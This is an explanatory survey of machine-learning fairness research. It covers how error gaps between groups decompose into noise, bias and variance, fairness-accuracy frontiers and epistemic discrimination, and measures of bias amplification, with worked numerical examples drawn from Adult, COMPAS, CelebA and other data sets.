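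The gap in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. On the full data set, the false negative gap was 0.06 and the false positive gap was 0.08. Extending the fitted curves to unlimited data gives gaps near 0.04 and 0.08, respectively. If the extrapolation is right, more data of the same kind would remove about a third of the false negative gap and none of the false positive gap.

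Noise may account for much of the rest. The nearest-neighbour method put the Bayes error between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women. Another method, based on the statistical distance between the classes, put it at no more than 0.040 for men and 0.027 for women. The two ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one is wrong. But all the methods give men the higher upper bound, which fits their higher overall error rate.

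Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps to find out where better features might help. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the classifier missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that "manager" may describe men's salaries better than women's, and that finer job categories could narrow the gap.

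The second data set contained clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients, which a logistic regression used to predict death in hospital. Error rates differed among five ethnic groups. White patients were the largest group but did not have the lowest error rate. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates. Some of the differences between groups shrank with more training data. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across the groups, and more data did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues recommend adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories for these patients.

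The third task was to predict the star rating of a book from the text of a review. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.36 for these and 0.22 for books by men. Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and increased the number for books by women from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for books by women fell well below the error for books by men, so more reviews of books by women could close this gap.

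The fitted curves also support this conclusion, but less convincingly. Their intercepts, 0.0011 and 0.0013, are almost equal, which would mean noise contributes almost nothing to the gap. But intercepts this low also imply that a review's text determines its star rating almost exactly, which is hard to believe.

### When more samples help

Chen and colleagues' curves depend only on the number of examples from the group itself, but a classifier trained on everyone can also learn from other groups. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) adds a second term, which shrinks as the total number of examples grows. In the paper's fits, accuracy on photographs of animals and of vehicles depended almost entirely on examples from the same group, while predictions of book ratings for one genre also benefited from reviews of another.

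Their model also gives the way to divide a fixed number of training examples among groups that minimizes overall error. If the groups differ only in size, each group's share of the data should be proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1), where p is the rate at which a group's own examples reduce error. With p equal to 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training data. Over-representing a minority can therefore minimize overall error as well as improve fairness.

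Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the fitted numbers literally, because many combinations of values fit equally well. For the Adult data, they estimated that the error for men would still be 0.16 with unlimited examples, which is within Chen and colleagues' nearest-neighbour range. Their estimate for women was zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, which does not rule out the nearest-neighbour range for women. A more basic problem is that a single power law cannot reproduce every learning curve. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves on standard classification tasks, some curves have a peak, where error rises with more data before falling again.

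Extra examples from a group may also improve accuracy for that group no more than examples from anyone else would. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned image and text classifiers on data sets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. Neither a group's initial under-representation nor its initial error rate reliably predicted how much a larger share of the data would help it.

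The difference between the pre-trained model's internal representations of the two groups, among cases with the same label, did predict it. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or view raised average accuracy within groups by two or three percentage points. These experiments changed the mixture of the data but not its total size, so they do not contradict the census result. They do mean that a high error rate in a small group does not by itself show that the group needs more examples of its own.

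### Levelling down in computer vision

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) uses a closely related decomposition to explain why many fairness methods fail on images. A simple model makes similar errors on its training data and on new data, so a constraint that equalizes the groups' errors during training tends to hold on new data too. A large neural network can classify its training images almost perfectly. Every group's training error is then near zero, so the constraint is met without changing the model. The gap appears only on new images, and the paper attributes it almost entirely to the difference in variance between groups.

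Zietlow and colleagues tested seven fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, comparing networks trained with each method to the same kind of network trained without it. The networks predicted 13 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, and the groups were men and women. The table shows average percentages before and after for four of the methods and for a remedy they designed.

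| Method | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | True positive rate, worse group | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 94.5 → 94.4 | 90.1 → 87.9 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup (interpolation) | 93.9 → 90.4 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Reweighting | 93.7 → 93.4 | 89.5 → 89.1 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Domain-independent training | 93.7 → 93.0 | 89.5 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
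| Synthetic images for the worse group | 94.5 → 94.4 | 90.1 → 90.4 | 61.3 → 59.8 | 12.5 → 14.3 |

All seven methods lowered accuracy in the worse group. Six also lowered it in the better group, and the seventh barely changed it there. The penalty cut the gap in true positive rates by more than two thirds, but it did so by lowering the rate in both groups. Reweighting and domain-independent training, however, raised the true positive rate in the worse group.

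Philosophers and lawyers call it levelling down when a policy achieves equality by making the better-off worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies the term to cases where the loss to one group is not needed for any gain to another. The CelebA results are more extreme, because the worse-off group loses accuracy too. Researchers can easily miss this if they report only overall accuracy and the size of the gap, since lower accuracy with a smaller gap looks like an ordinary trade-off.

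Zietlow and colleagues' remedy targets variance. It uses an image generator to interpolate between similar images and adds the resulting synthetic images to the training set, concentrating on whichever group does worse on held-out data. It raised the worse group's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and the gap in true positive rates grew. When they defined four groups by gender and true label, the lowest group accuracy rose from 62% to 68%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so reducing variance did not remove the trade-off between groups.

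Their theory also sets noise to zero because the data set records only one label per picture. Two people could still disagree about whether a face is "chubby", so some of the error they attribute to variance may be noise, which more images would not remove.

Later work supports their diagnosis that constraints fail when a model fits its training data perfectly. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with the CelebA study, reports the same failure in tabular data. A decision tree trained on the Adult data under an equal opportunity constraint had no gap on its training set but a gap of 8.8 percentage points on new data. OxonFair instead uses held-out data to choose a separate cut-off for each group, which reduced the gap to 1.1 points with the same 81% accuracy. On the CelebA attributes most closely tied to gender, it reduced the gap from 26.4 to 3.9 points,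 while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%.

OxonFair can also set a minimum for every group, which guards against levelling down. When Delaney and colleagues required a true positive rate of at least 90% in each group on CelebA, OxonFair reached an accuracy of 81.8%. The ordinary network reached 77.6% when they lowered a single cut-off for everyone until it met the requirement.

### Averaging over many models

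The gap in Chen and colleagues' theorem is an average over training sets, whereas an auditor usually examines one trained model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much this difference matters by training 101 models on resampled versions of each data set. They defined variance as the chance that two of these models disagree about a person, which equals 2V(1 − V) in the notation above. For about a quarter of the people in the COMPAS test data, the random forests split almost evenly, so the decision depended on which model was used.

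Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by vote, and withheld a decision if the chance that two models agreed was below 75%, so a decision required about 85% of the models to give the same answer. Accuracy improved, and in almost all their tasks the groups' error rates were close to equal without any fairness constraint. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported on these benchmarks comes from examining only a few models, and they found little evidence of a trade-off with accuracy.

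That conclusion has limits. The method avoids hard cases, and with random forests on COMPAS it would withhold a decision for almost half the people. Gaps can also persist among the people who do receive a decision. In the Adult data, their gap in false negative rates was still 4.1 percentage points, down from 6.3. Ceccon and colleagues averaged their COMPAS gap over ten runs, so an unlucky choice of model does not explain it.

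Voting without abstention also reduces variance, but the benefit may go to either group. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) averaged the predictions of 20 neural networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. On a CelebA task of recognizing blond hair, average accuracy rose from 92% to 94%, while accuracy for blond men, who are rare in the data, rose from 9% to 22%. On other image datasets, the categories that a single network classified least accurately also gained the most, and the networks disagreed most on these categories.

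*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found that combining several networks often helped the advantaged group more. When ten networks jointly judged whether a face belonged to someone aged 40 or over, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, but the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew by 1.7 points. In some other tasks the gap shrank slightly. The paper traces the unequal gains to how much the networks disagree about each group.

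The decomposition accounts for both findings. Averaging removes variance but leaves noise and statistical bias in place, so it helps most where the networks disagree and the majority is right. If variance had been raising the advantaged group's error, it was hiding part of the gap, and removing it makes the gap wider. Schweighofer and colleagues narrowed the gap again by using Hardt and colleagues' method to adjust the cut-off for each group, and the ensemble kept its advantage in accuracy.

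## Measuring the distance to the best achievable fair classifier

Chen and colleagues' decomposition explains where a gap in error rates comes from, but a lender cannot use it to work out how much accuracy a better method could recover while meeting a given fairness requirement. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) address that question by comparing a trained model with the best achievable classifier for the same population under the same requirement. They call the limit set by the data distribution "aleatoric discrimination" and the trained model's shortfall from that limit "epistemic discrimination".

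The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" come from research on uncertainty, where epistemic uncertainty is the part that more knowledge can remove and aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) still uses them in that sense, so the terms have more than one meaning in the fairness literature.

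### What the split divides

The limit is the fairness-accuracy frontier with no restriction on the hypothesis class:

F(δ) = max { accuracy(h) : disparity(h) ≤ δ }, over all classifiers h

Here h can be any function of the features, including one that makes some decisions at random. When δ is 1, the constraint excludes nothing, so F(1) is the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which equals one minus the noise. The epistemic discrimination of a model with disparity d is F(d) minus the model's accuracy.

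The frontier is easy to compute for the borrowers known only by their income type. Steady earners make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Of the steady earners, 95% repay, compared with 40% of the irregular earners. Approving only the steady earners is the right decision for 155 of the 200 people, but the two groups' true positive rates differ by 0.53. Approving some irregular earners at random narrows this gap with the least loss of accuracy. Approving all of them closes the gap but lowers accuracy from 0.775 to 0.675. Between these two policies, the best achievable accuracy rises linearly with the permitted gap.

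Without random decisions, only the two ends of that line would be available. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) proves more generally that, for equalized odds, the best frontier with randomization is the lowest concave curve that is never below the frontier without it. The paper measures both usefulness and disparity in units of information.

Now suppose that the lender's trained model approves 90% of steady earners and 40% of irregular earners.

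| | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy | Accuracy lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 1.000 | |
| Best classifier, no constraint | 0.53 | 0.775 | 0.225 (noise) |
| Best classifier with a gap of at most 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.725 | 0.050 (cost of the constraint) |
| The lender's model | 0.27 | 0.690 | 0.035 (epistemic discrimination) |

The last two classifiers have the same disparity, so replacing the lender's model with the best one would raise accuracy by 3.5 points without changing the disparity. The method therefore divides the loss of accuracy at a given level of fairness, not the disparity itself.

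Holding accuracy fixed also divides the disparity, but the division depends on the accuracy chosen. At an accuracy of 0.69, a classifier needs a gap of only 0.08, so the lender could remove 0.19 of its gap without losing accuracy. The remaining 0.08 is not fixed by the data, because the lender could eliminate it by accepting an accuracy of 0.675.

The limit also depends on what information the classifier may use. If it could use each borrower's group, the lender could equalize the true positive rates by approving about 85% of the irregular earners in group B and none in group A, with an accuracy of 0.707 instead of 0.675. Wang and colleagues list limited training data, noisy labels and the limitations of learning algorithms as possible causes of epistemic unfairness, so "epistemic" doesn't simply mean "caused by the model".

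### From classifiers to tables of rates

Searching through every possible classifier is impossible in most real problems, because there are too many combinations of features. Wang and colleagues search through tables of rates instead. For people in group s with label y, let P(ŷ | s, y) be the share who receive the prediction ŷ, and let μ(s, y) be the share of the population that they make up. Accuracy is then a weighted sum:

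accuracy = Σ μ(s, y) P(y | s, y), summed over all groups s and labels y

The gaps in positive decisions, true positive rates, false positive rates and overall accuracy are also simple sums of these rates. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, the problem has only eight unknowns.

An earlier method required only that the rates in each row of the table add up to one. The best table is then the one with true positive rates of 1 and false positive rates of 0 in both groups, which any real classifier may be unable to produce. In the borrower example, a classifier that sees only income type cannot produce it, because group A's true positive rate can be at most 0.65 above its false positive rate. If the features carried no information about group or label, the approval rate would have to be the same for all four combinations of group and label. When Wang and colleagues ran their algorithm with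 only the row requirement, the estimated limit was close to 100% accuracy at every level of fairness.

To describe the attainable tables, they used a result that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could produce the second by scrambling the first, without looking at the truth. A classifier's predictions are a scrambled version of the features, since the classifier computes them from the features alone. So a table of rates is attainable exactly when predictions with those rates would never help a gambler more than the features do, in any bet on a person's group and label.

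Suppose the gambler can choose among k bets, and bet i pays aᵢ(s, y), a number between −1 and 1, if the person belongs to group s and has label y. Let g(s, y | x) be the probability of that combination for someone with features x. The table must satisfy

Σ_ŷ maxᵢ Σ aᵢ(s, y) μ(s, y) P(ŷ | s, y) ≤ E [ maxᵢ Σ aᵢ(s, y) g(s, y | X) ]

where the inner sums run over s and y. The left side is the gambler's best average payoff after seeing only the prediction, and the right side is the best average payoff after seeing the features. The perfect table fails this test with a plain bet on repayment that pays 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. Someone with perfect predictions would earn 1 every time. Someone who knows only the income type guesses right 77.5% of the time and earns 0.55 on average.

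### Closing in on the limit

There are infinitely many possible bets, so Wang and colleagues' algorithm collects only those that rule something out:

1. Train a model to estimate g, the probability of each combination of group and label given the features.
2. Find the most accurate table that meets the fairness requirement and all the inequalities collected so far. This is a convex program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably.
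3. Search for the bets on which this table's predictions beat the features by the widest margin.
4. If there are none, stop. Otherwise, add the inequality for those bets and go back to step 2.

In the borrower example, with a permitted gap of zero, the first pass returns the perfect table, which has an accuracy of 1. This table violates the bets on repayment most, and the resulting inequality caps accuracy at 0.775. The second pass finds a table with that accuracy and no gap, but this table is still impossible. Adding bets whose payoffs also depend on the group lowers the cap towards the true limit of 0.675.

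Wang and colleagues proved that, for a given k, the tables approach the best table that satisfies the inequalities. In their tests, they set k to 6 and allowed 20 rounds. For yes-or-no predictions, k = 2 is enough, because a gambler who sees only a yes or a no has at most two bets to choose.

If the algorithm stops early, some inequalities are missing, so it may still allow a table that no classifier could produce. Its answer can then be too high but not too low, so it is an upper bound on the best achievable accuracy. A trained classifier gives a lower bound, because the best accuracy at its level of disparity is at least its own. When the two bounds are close, the best achievable accuracy is known to within a narrow range.

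This reasoning requires an accurate estimate of g. An overconfident estimate makes the features look more informative than they are and so raises the upper bound, while an underconfident one can put the estimated bound below the true limit.

### Close to the limit on four data sets

Wang and colleagues used the algorithm to judge five existing methods for making classifiers fairer. One, Reduction, trains a model under a fairness constraint. The other four, including FairProjection and the method of Hardt and colleagues, adjust the output of a finished model. Wang and colleagues measured disparity by equalized odds, taken as the largest difference between groups in any of the rates.

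On Adult and COMPAS, the researchers first applied Reduction and FairProjection to a classifier that was close to Bayes-optimal. The curves of accuracy against disparity almost touched the upper bound, so the bound was tight and both methods were nearly as good as possible. The leading methods stayed close to the bound when they started from an ordinary random forest. Results were similar on German Credit and on HSLS, a survey of US high school students. The HSLS task was to predict which of five ranges a student's mathematics score fell into, with students divided into four racial groups.

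By 2022, a survey had counted nearly 400 methods for reducing unfairness. Wang and colleagues conclude that developing more methods for clean data sets like these brings diminishing returns, because little epistemic discrimination is left to remove.

However, the experiments were semi-synthetic. The researchers trained each model on an entire data set and drew the test examples from that same data set, which served as the population. This removed sampling error from the estimate of the limit, but also the difference between training data and new data. Delaney and colleagues' decision tree, whose gap appeared only on new data, would have shown no gap in a semi-synthetic test. The finding is therefore about what these methods can do with practically unlimited data.

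With a limited sample, even a well-chosen method can miss the frontier. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) bound how far short of it a designer may fall in the worst case. They show that the effects of a limited sample can differ between groups, and work out how best to divide the sample among them. So some of a model's epistemic discrimination may come from having too few examples, and choosing another fairness method would not remove it.

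The limit also applies only to the features that Wang and colleagues kept, so a model on this frontier could still improve a lot with one more feature. For Adult, they kept sex, age, weekly hours, education, marital status and relationship status, with age and hours grouped into bands. They left out occupation, including the finer job categories that Chen and colleagues had suggested.

### Erasing part of one group's data

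Wang and colleagues also erased some of the data to see whether the limit itself would move. They erased each feature of each woman in Adult with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%, and did the same for African-American defendants in COMPAS. For men and white defendants, the probability was always 10%. They then filled each blank with the feature's most common value (imputation) and recomputed the upper bound and the results of Reduction.

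Both fell as more values went missing. The remaining features contained less information about the women, so predictions for them got worse, and equalized odds required the predictions for men to be similarly poor. Reduction could still make the groups' rates more equal, but accuracy was much lower. In Wang and colleagues' terms, aleatoric discrimination had grown, and no method that works from the filled-in data can recover the lost accuracy.

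Data is often missing more for some groups than for others. In the HSLS dataset, the education of a student's second caregiver is missing for 35.5% of White and Asian students and 51.0% of students from under-represented minorities (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023). Their paper, *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, also proves that filling in missing values can lower the limit on what a fair classifier can achieve, because the fact that a value is missing may be informative.

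Suppose that 30 of 100 people skip a survey question about drinking, and that all 30 have an alcohol problem. Of the other 70, who do not, half answer "yes" and half answer "no". A classifier that uses the blanks can classify everyone correctly. If the analyst replaces every blank with "yes", or every blank with "no", the 30 become indistinguishable from the 35 people without the problem who gave that answer. The best classifier then predicts that nobody has the problem and is right 70% of the time, and neither more data nor a more flexible model would improve on that.

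The simplest remedy is to add, for each original feature, another that records whether its value was missing. When Feng and colleagues tried this on Adult and COMPAS, it clearly helped if a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself, and made little difference otherwise. Wang and colleagues erased values at random within each group, so imputation may explain only a small part of the fall they found. Even so, they computed the limit after imputation, so an engineer's choice of how to fill in missing values counts as a property of the data. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic discrimination therefore depends on which steps come before the measurement.

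### Estimating the limit from soft labels

In November 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a way to estimate the frontier from soft labels, without using the features or searching over tables. A soft label, c, is the probability that a case is positive, given its features and group. If 35 of 50 people who look at a picture see an animal in it, its soft label is about 0.7. The best possible classifier answers "animal" and is wrong with probability 0.3, so averaging the smaller of c and 1 − c over many cases estimates the noise directly.

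To extend this to the frontier, the method also needs each group's cut-off. For demographic parity, the cut-offs are

1/2 + λ/(2π₁) for the group with more approvals, and 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) for the other

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population and λ sets the strength of the correction. For equal opportunity, they are 1/(2 − λ/π₁₁) and 1/(2 + λ/π₁₀), where π₁₁ and π₁₀ are the shares of the population that belong to each group and are positive. Sharma and colleagues split the soft labels into two sets. They use the first to estimate the shares and the cut-offs, and the second to estimate the error rate and the gap that those cut-offs produce. Approving someone adds 1 − c to the expected number of errors, and rejecting them adds c.

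For example, suppose the soft labels are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for four people in group A, and 0.7, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 for four people in group B. For simplicity, we use the same eight people in both steps.

| λ | Cut-off, group A | Cut-off, group B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in approvals | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.288 |
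| 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.300 |
| 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.325 |

Each row is a point on the estimated frontier. To reach a chosen gap, the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible values of λ. The published pseudocode updates this range in the wrong direction. A larger λ reduces the gap, so λ has to rise while the gap is too large.

The method assumes a yes-or-no label, two groups and a classifier that knows each person's group. The soft labels must be the true probabilities, and they must be spread smoothly within each group. The borrowers would not meet this last condition, because they have only two possible probabilities of repaying. Under these assumptions, the estimates approach the true values as the number of soft labels grows, and Sharma and colleagues calculated how many are enough. Stronger corrections and smaller groups require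 more soft labels. In the bound for demographic parity, the number needed to locate a group's cut-off can grow with the inverse fourth power of the group's share, so halving the share could multiply the number by 16. The guarantees hold for values of λ fixed in advance, and do not yet fully cover a search that picks each value after looking at the data.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. They generated the first from normal distributions, so they could calculate the true probabilities. The second was CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures, each labelled by about 50 people. No standard fairness data set comes with soft labels, so they invented a task with one division of the pictures (such as animals versus artefacts) as the label and another as the group. The third was Adult, with soft labels from a logistic regression.

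In all three, the estimated frontier had a lower error at each level of disparity than Reduction, OxonFair and a third method, Fairret, and it varied least over five runs. The competing methods often failed to reach the Bayes error even where the fairness constraint imposed no restriction. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these methods were overfitting. If so, this part of their excess error is an ordinary learning problem and not a result of enforcing fairness. Overfitting would also explain why Reduction almost reached the limit in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the training data and the population were the same.

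These results are most convincing for the generated data. On Adult, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the logistic regression. If a person's true chance of a high income is 0.7 and the regression estimates it at 0.9, the method counts an expected error of 0.1 instead of 0.3. An overconfident estimate of the limit would lie below every competitor's error, just as a correct one would.

One competitor reported lower errors than the new method in almost all the tests of demographic parity. In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) look for the best fair representation, a recoding of the data that reveals little about the group and as much as possible about the label. They prove that each point in an optimal recoding needs to combine at most one kind of person from each group, and that only people's probabilities of a positive label matter.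 This reduces the search to a small problem on a grid of probabilities.

Sharma and colleagues argue that this method targets a different, lower bound, and that comparisons with it therefore exaggerate how far other methods fall short. For demographic parity, though, the two targets are the same in theory, because a classifier that uses a recoding cannot have a larger gap than the recoding itself, and a classifier's own decisions are already a recoding. The disagreement more likely comes from how the two methods estimate the limit from finite data.

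The soft-label method is simpler than Wang and colleagues' algorithm, estimates the limit itself instead of an upper bound, and comes with a calculation of how much data it needs. But Wang and colleagues' algorithm covers more cases, including several groups, several classes, several fairness requirements at once, and classifiers that do not see the group. Sharma and colleagues did not include that algorithm in their tests, so it is unknown how closely the two estimates agree on the same data. Both methods assume the labels, hard or soft, are correct, so a model could reach either limit while reproducing errors in the data.

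## Disparity that a model adds to what the data contain

The borrowers known only by their income type repay at different rates, 84% in group A and 51% in group B. The most accurate classifier approves everyone with a steady income and nobody else, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A gap of 0.33 in the records has become a gap of 0.60 in the decisions. Researchers call this bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies the automated scoring of English learners, defines it as

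amplification = gap in predictions − gap in training labels

where each gap is a difference between groups in the rate of positives. For the borrowers it is 0.27, although the records are accurate and the classifier is optimal. Positive amplification therefore does not prove that a better model was available. In other cases the extra disparity comes from the way a model learns, and a different model or training procedure would avoid it.

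### Measuring amplification

Zhao and colleagues proposed the first widely used measure in a 2017 paper on image recognition, *Men Also Like Shopping*. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this measure can indicate a large reduction in bias when bias has grown. The table restates one of their cases using photographs of people who may or may not be cooking.

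| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90 | 30 |
| Actually cooking | 30 | 20 |
| Share actually cooking | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Labelled "cooking" by the model | 0 | 30 |
| Share labelled "cooking" | 0 | 1 |

The older measure treats cooking as linked to men because men appear in more than half of the cooking photographs (30 of 50). Men appear in none of the photographs that the model labels "cooking", so their share falls from 0.6 to 0 and the score is −0.6. But men are the majority in the cooking photographs only because the data set contains three times as many men as women. A woman in the data set is twice as likely as a man to be cooking, and the model has exaggerated that difference.

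Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure corrects this fault by comparing rates within each group. It first checks whether a group has the label more or less often than it would if group and label were unrelated. It then counts a change in the group's rate as positive if the change strengthens that link between group and label. Here the women's rate rises by 0.33 and the men's falls by 0.33. Both changes strengthen the link, so the average is +0.33. With two groups and one yes-or-no label, the score is half the growth in the gap.

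The fault also occurs in practice. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, contains about 2.5 times as many men as women. The older measure linked ovens to men and gave a score of −0.10 for ovens, although the model over-associated them with women.

The word "directional" refers to a separate correction. A model that predicts both the object and the person's gender can make mistakes in either, and the older measure mixes them. In the COCO photographs labelled as containing a keyboard, the share of men rose from 0.70 in the data to 0.83 in the predictions. The rise came from the gender predictor, which guessed "man" too often when a keyboard was present, even though the model detected keyboards too rarely in men's photographs. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the gender predictor's cut-off so that it predicted men as often as they appeared, the older measure's average over all objects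 fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

A perfectly accurate classifier has zero amplification, so the measure is easier to reconcile with accuracy than demographic parity. However, it relies on the recorded labels being correct. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in the COMPAS risk scores, which were designed to match each group's recorded reoffending rate, but large differences in false positive rates. A different model can amplify the disparity in the same records. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) trained a logistic regression on COMPAS data. Black people received the favourable outcome 48% as often as everyone else in the data, and 37% as often in the predictions.

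The directional measure also fails on balanced data sets, because it counts increases in the direction of an existing link and these data sets have none. In simulations reported in *DPA* (2024), its score stayed at zero whenever the data set was balanced, however biased the predictions were.

### Many weak features

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) traced one kind of amplification to gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its training loss. Without dividing people into groups, the paper measured how much more often a classifier predicts a class than that class occurs.

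Suppose that half of all borrowers default. One feature strongly indicates default, another strongly indicates repayment, and hundreds more each weakly indicate default. The best classifier gives the weak features small weights, because most of their variation is noise. With few training examples, gradient descent makes these weights too large. Each error is small, but nearly all of them shift the prediction toward default, so they add up. Random variation in the weak features then leads the classifier to predict default for many borrowers who would repay, and it predicts default for well over half of borrowers overall.

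In simulations with 100 to 1,000 training examples, the excess grew with more weak features and shrank with more examples. The data were balanced between the two classes, and the Bayes-optimal classifier would have shown no excess. When Leino and colleagues trained a support vector machine, another linear classifier, gradient descent produced the same excess, but a different optimization method produced little. The training procedure therefore caused the excess, but only because the data were scarce and the features lopsided.

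Over-predicting default from faint signs creates a disparity between groups if those signs are more common in one group. Small differences in address, job history and spending could each count slightly against the same people.

### Easy groups and hard groups

A model may also serve one group worse because that group's pattern is harder to learn. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested whether training on both groups together makes this difference worse. They first trained a separate model on each group and recorded the gap in test accuracy, d̃. They then trained one model on everybody and recorded its gap, d. The amplification factor is

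k = d / d̃

Suppose separate models classify 90% of one group and 80% of the other correctly, while the joint model classifies 89% and 75% correctly. The gap has grown from 10 points to 14, so k is 1.4. Because k is based on accuracy rather than the rate of positive decisions, it can detect amplification in balanced data, where the directional measure cannot.

Balanced data make the comparison a test of the model's contribution. When the groups have the same number of examples and the same mix of labels, neither group dominates the joint model's training, and group membership does not predict the label. One group's data may still be intrinsically harder to learn, but this also affects the separate models, so d̃ already includes it. Any further gap comes from using a single model to learn both groups' patterns.

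Bell and Sagun built such tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures. In one, the joint model had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals (the easy group) and medium-sized mammals from carnivores (the hard group). It learned the easy group's training pictures much sooner. It eventually classified every training picture in both groups correctly, but on new pictures it was still less accurate for the hard group, and the gap was larger than the one between the separate models. The joint model had twice as much training data as each separate model but was less accurate on average, so a difference in the amount of data is unlikely to explain the larger gap.

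Bell and Sagun attribute the extra gap to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions first. Fitting the easy group reduces the loss fastest, so the model learns that group's pattern early. It must then fit the hard group with its remaining capacity and training, and can do so by memorizing examples instead of learning a rule that also works on new ones.

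Across 30 tasks, k was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much smaller one. LeNet's lower k doesn't make it a better choice, because it was inaccurate for all groups. Widening ResNet-18's layers reduced k almost to 1, which is consistent with the idea that the groups compete for capacity. During training, k peaked early at about 1.2 and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early can leave a larger gap between groups.

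*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a network moves beyond simple patterns. It treats learning as compression, so a complex rule is worth adopting only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the rule's own description. More examples can therefore move a network from a shortcut to a more complex feature. In other cases, limiting the data protects the network from complex but unreliable cues.

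### Faces and household objects

Two further experiments used pictures, one grouping them by race and the other by income. For the first, Bell and Sagun used FairFace, a collection of face photographs that annotators labelled by perceived age and race. They equalized the number of photographs and the mix of ages across racial groups, then trained ResNet-18 to predict age. For faces annotated as Black, the joint model's accuracy gap was larger than the separate models' gap in all but one comparison with another group. For faces annotated as white, joint training made every gap smaller than expected.

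The other data set, Dollar Street, contains pictures of objects from households with very different incomes. The task was to recognize 138 kinds of object, and the groups were income quartiles with equal numbers of pictures. The joint model did worse on the poorest quartile than on most of the others, and the gaps between the poorest quartile and each of the other three were larger than with separate models. The joint model slightly reduced the gaps between the richest quartile and the two middle ones.

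The income result is weaker evidence than the face result. Bell and Sagun had too few pictures to give each income quartile the same mix of objects, so some of the difference may come from the mix of labels. The classifier also used features from a network trained on ImageNet, whose pictures come disproportionately from the United States. This may be part of why the poorest households' pictures were hard to classify, but it does not by itself explain why joint training widened the gap, because the separate models used the same features.

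### When the group is easier to recognize than the class

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the data link group to label and a model can use that link as a shortcut. They randomly divided the classes of standard image collections into positive and negative, and made two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures. They inverted positive pictures with probability 1/2 − ε and negative ones with probability 1/2 + ε, so 20% of positives and 80% of negatives were inverted when ε was 0.3. They then applied the directional measure to the networks' predictions.

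Amplification was zero when ε was zero, as the measure requires. It was generally positive at intermediate values of ε, and zero or negative when inversion determined the label completely, because the link between them could not become any stronger.

As the network's capacity grew, amplification first fell and then rose again. Small networks amplified the link because inversion was easier to detect than the object in the picture. Hall and colleagues suggest that the largest networks could detect both, and used the inversion to become more confident. Overconfidence, meaning that a network is right less often than its predicted probabilities imply, was only weakly related to amplification. The two rose together in large networks but moved in opposite directions in small ones.

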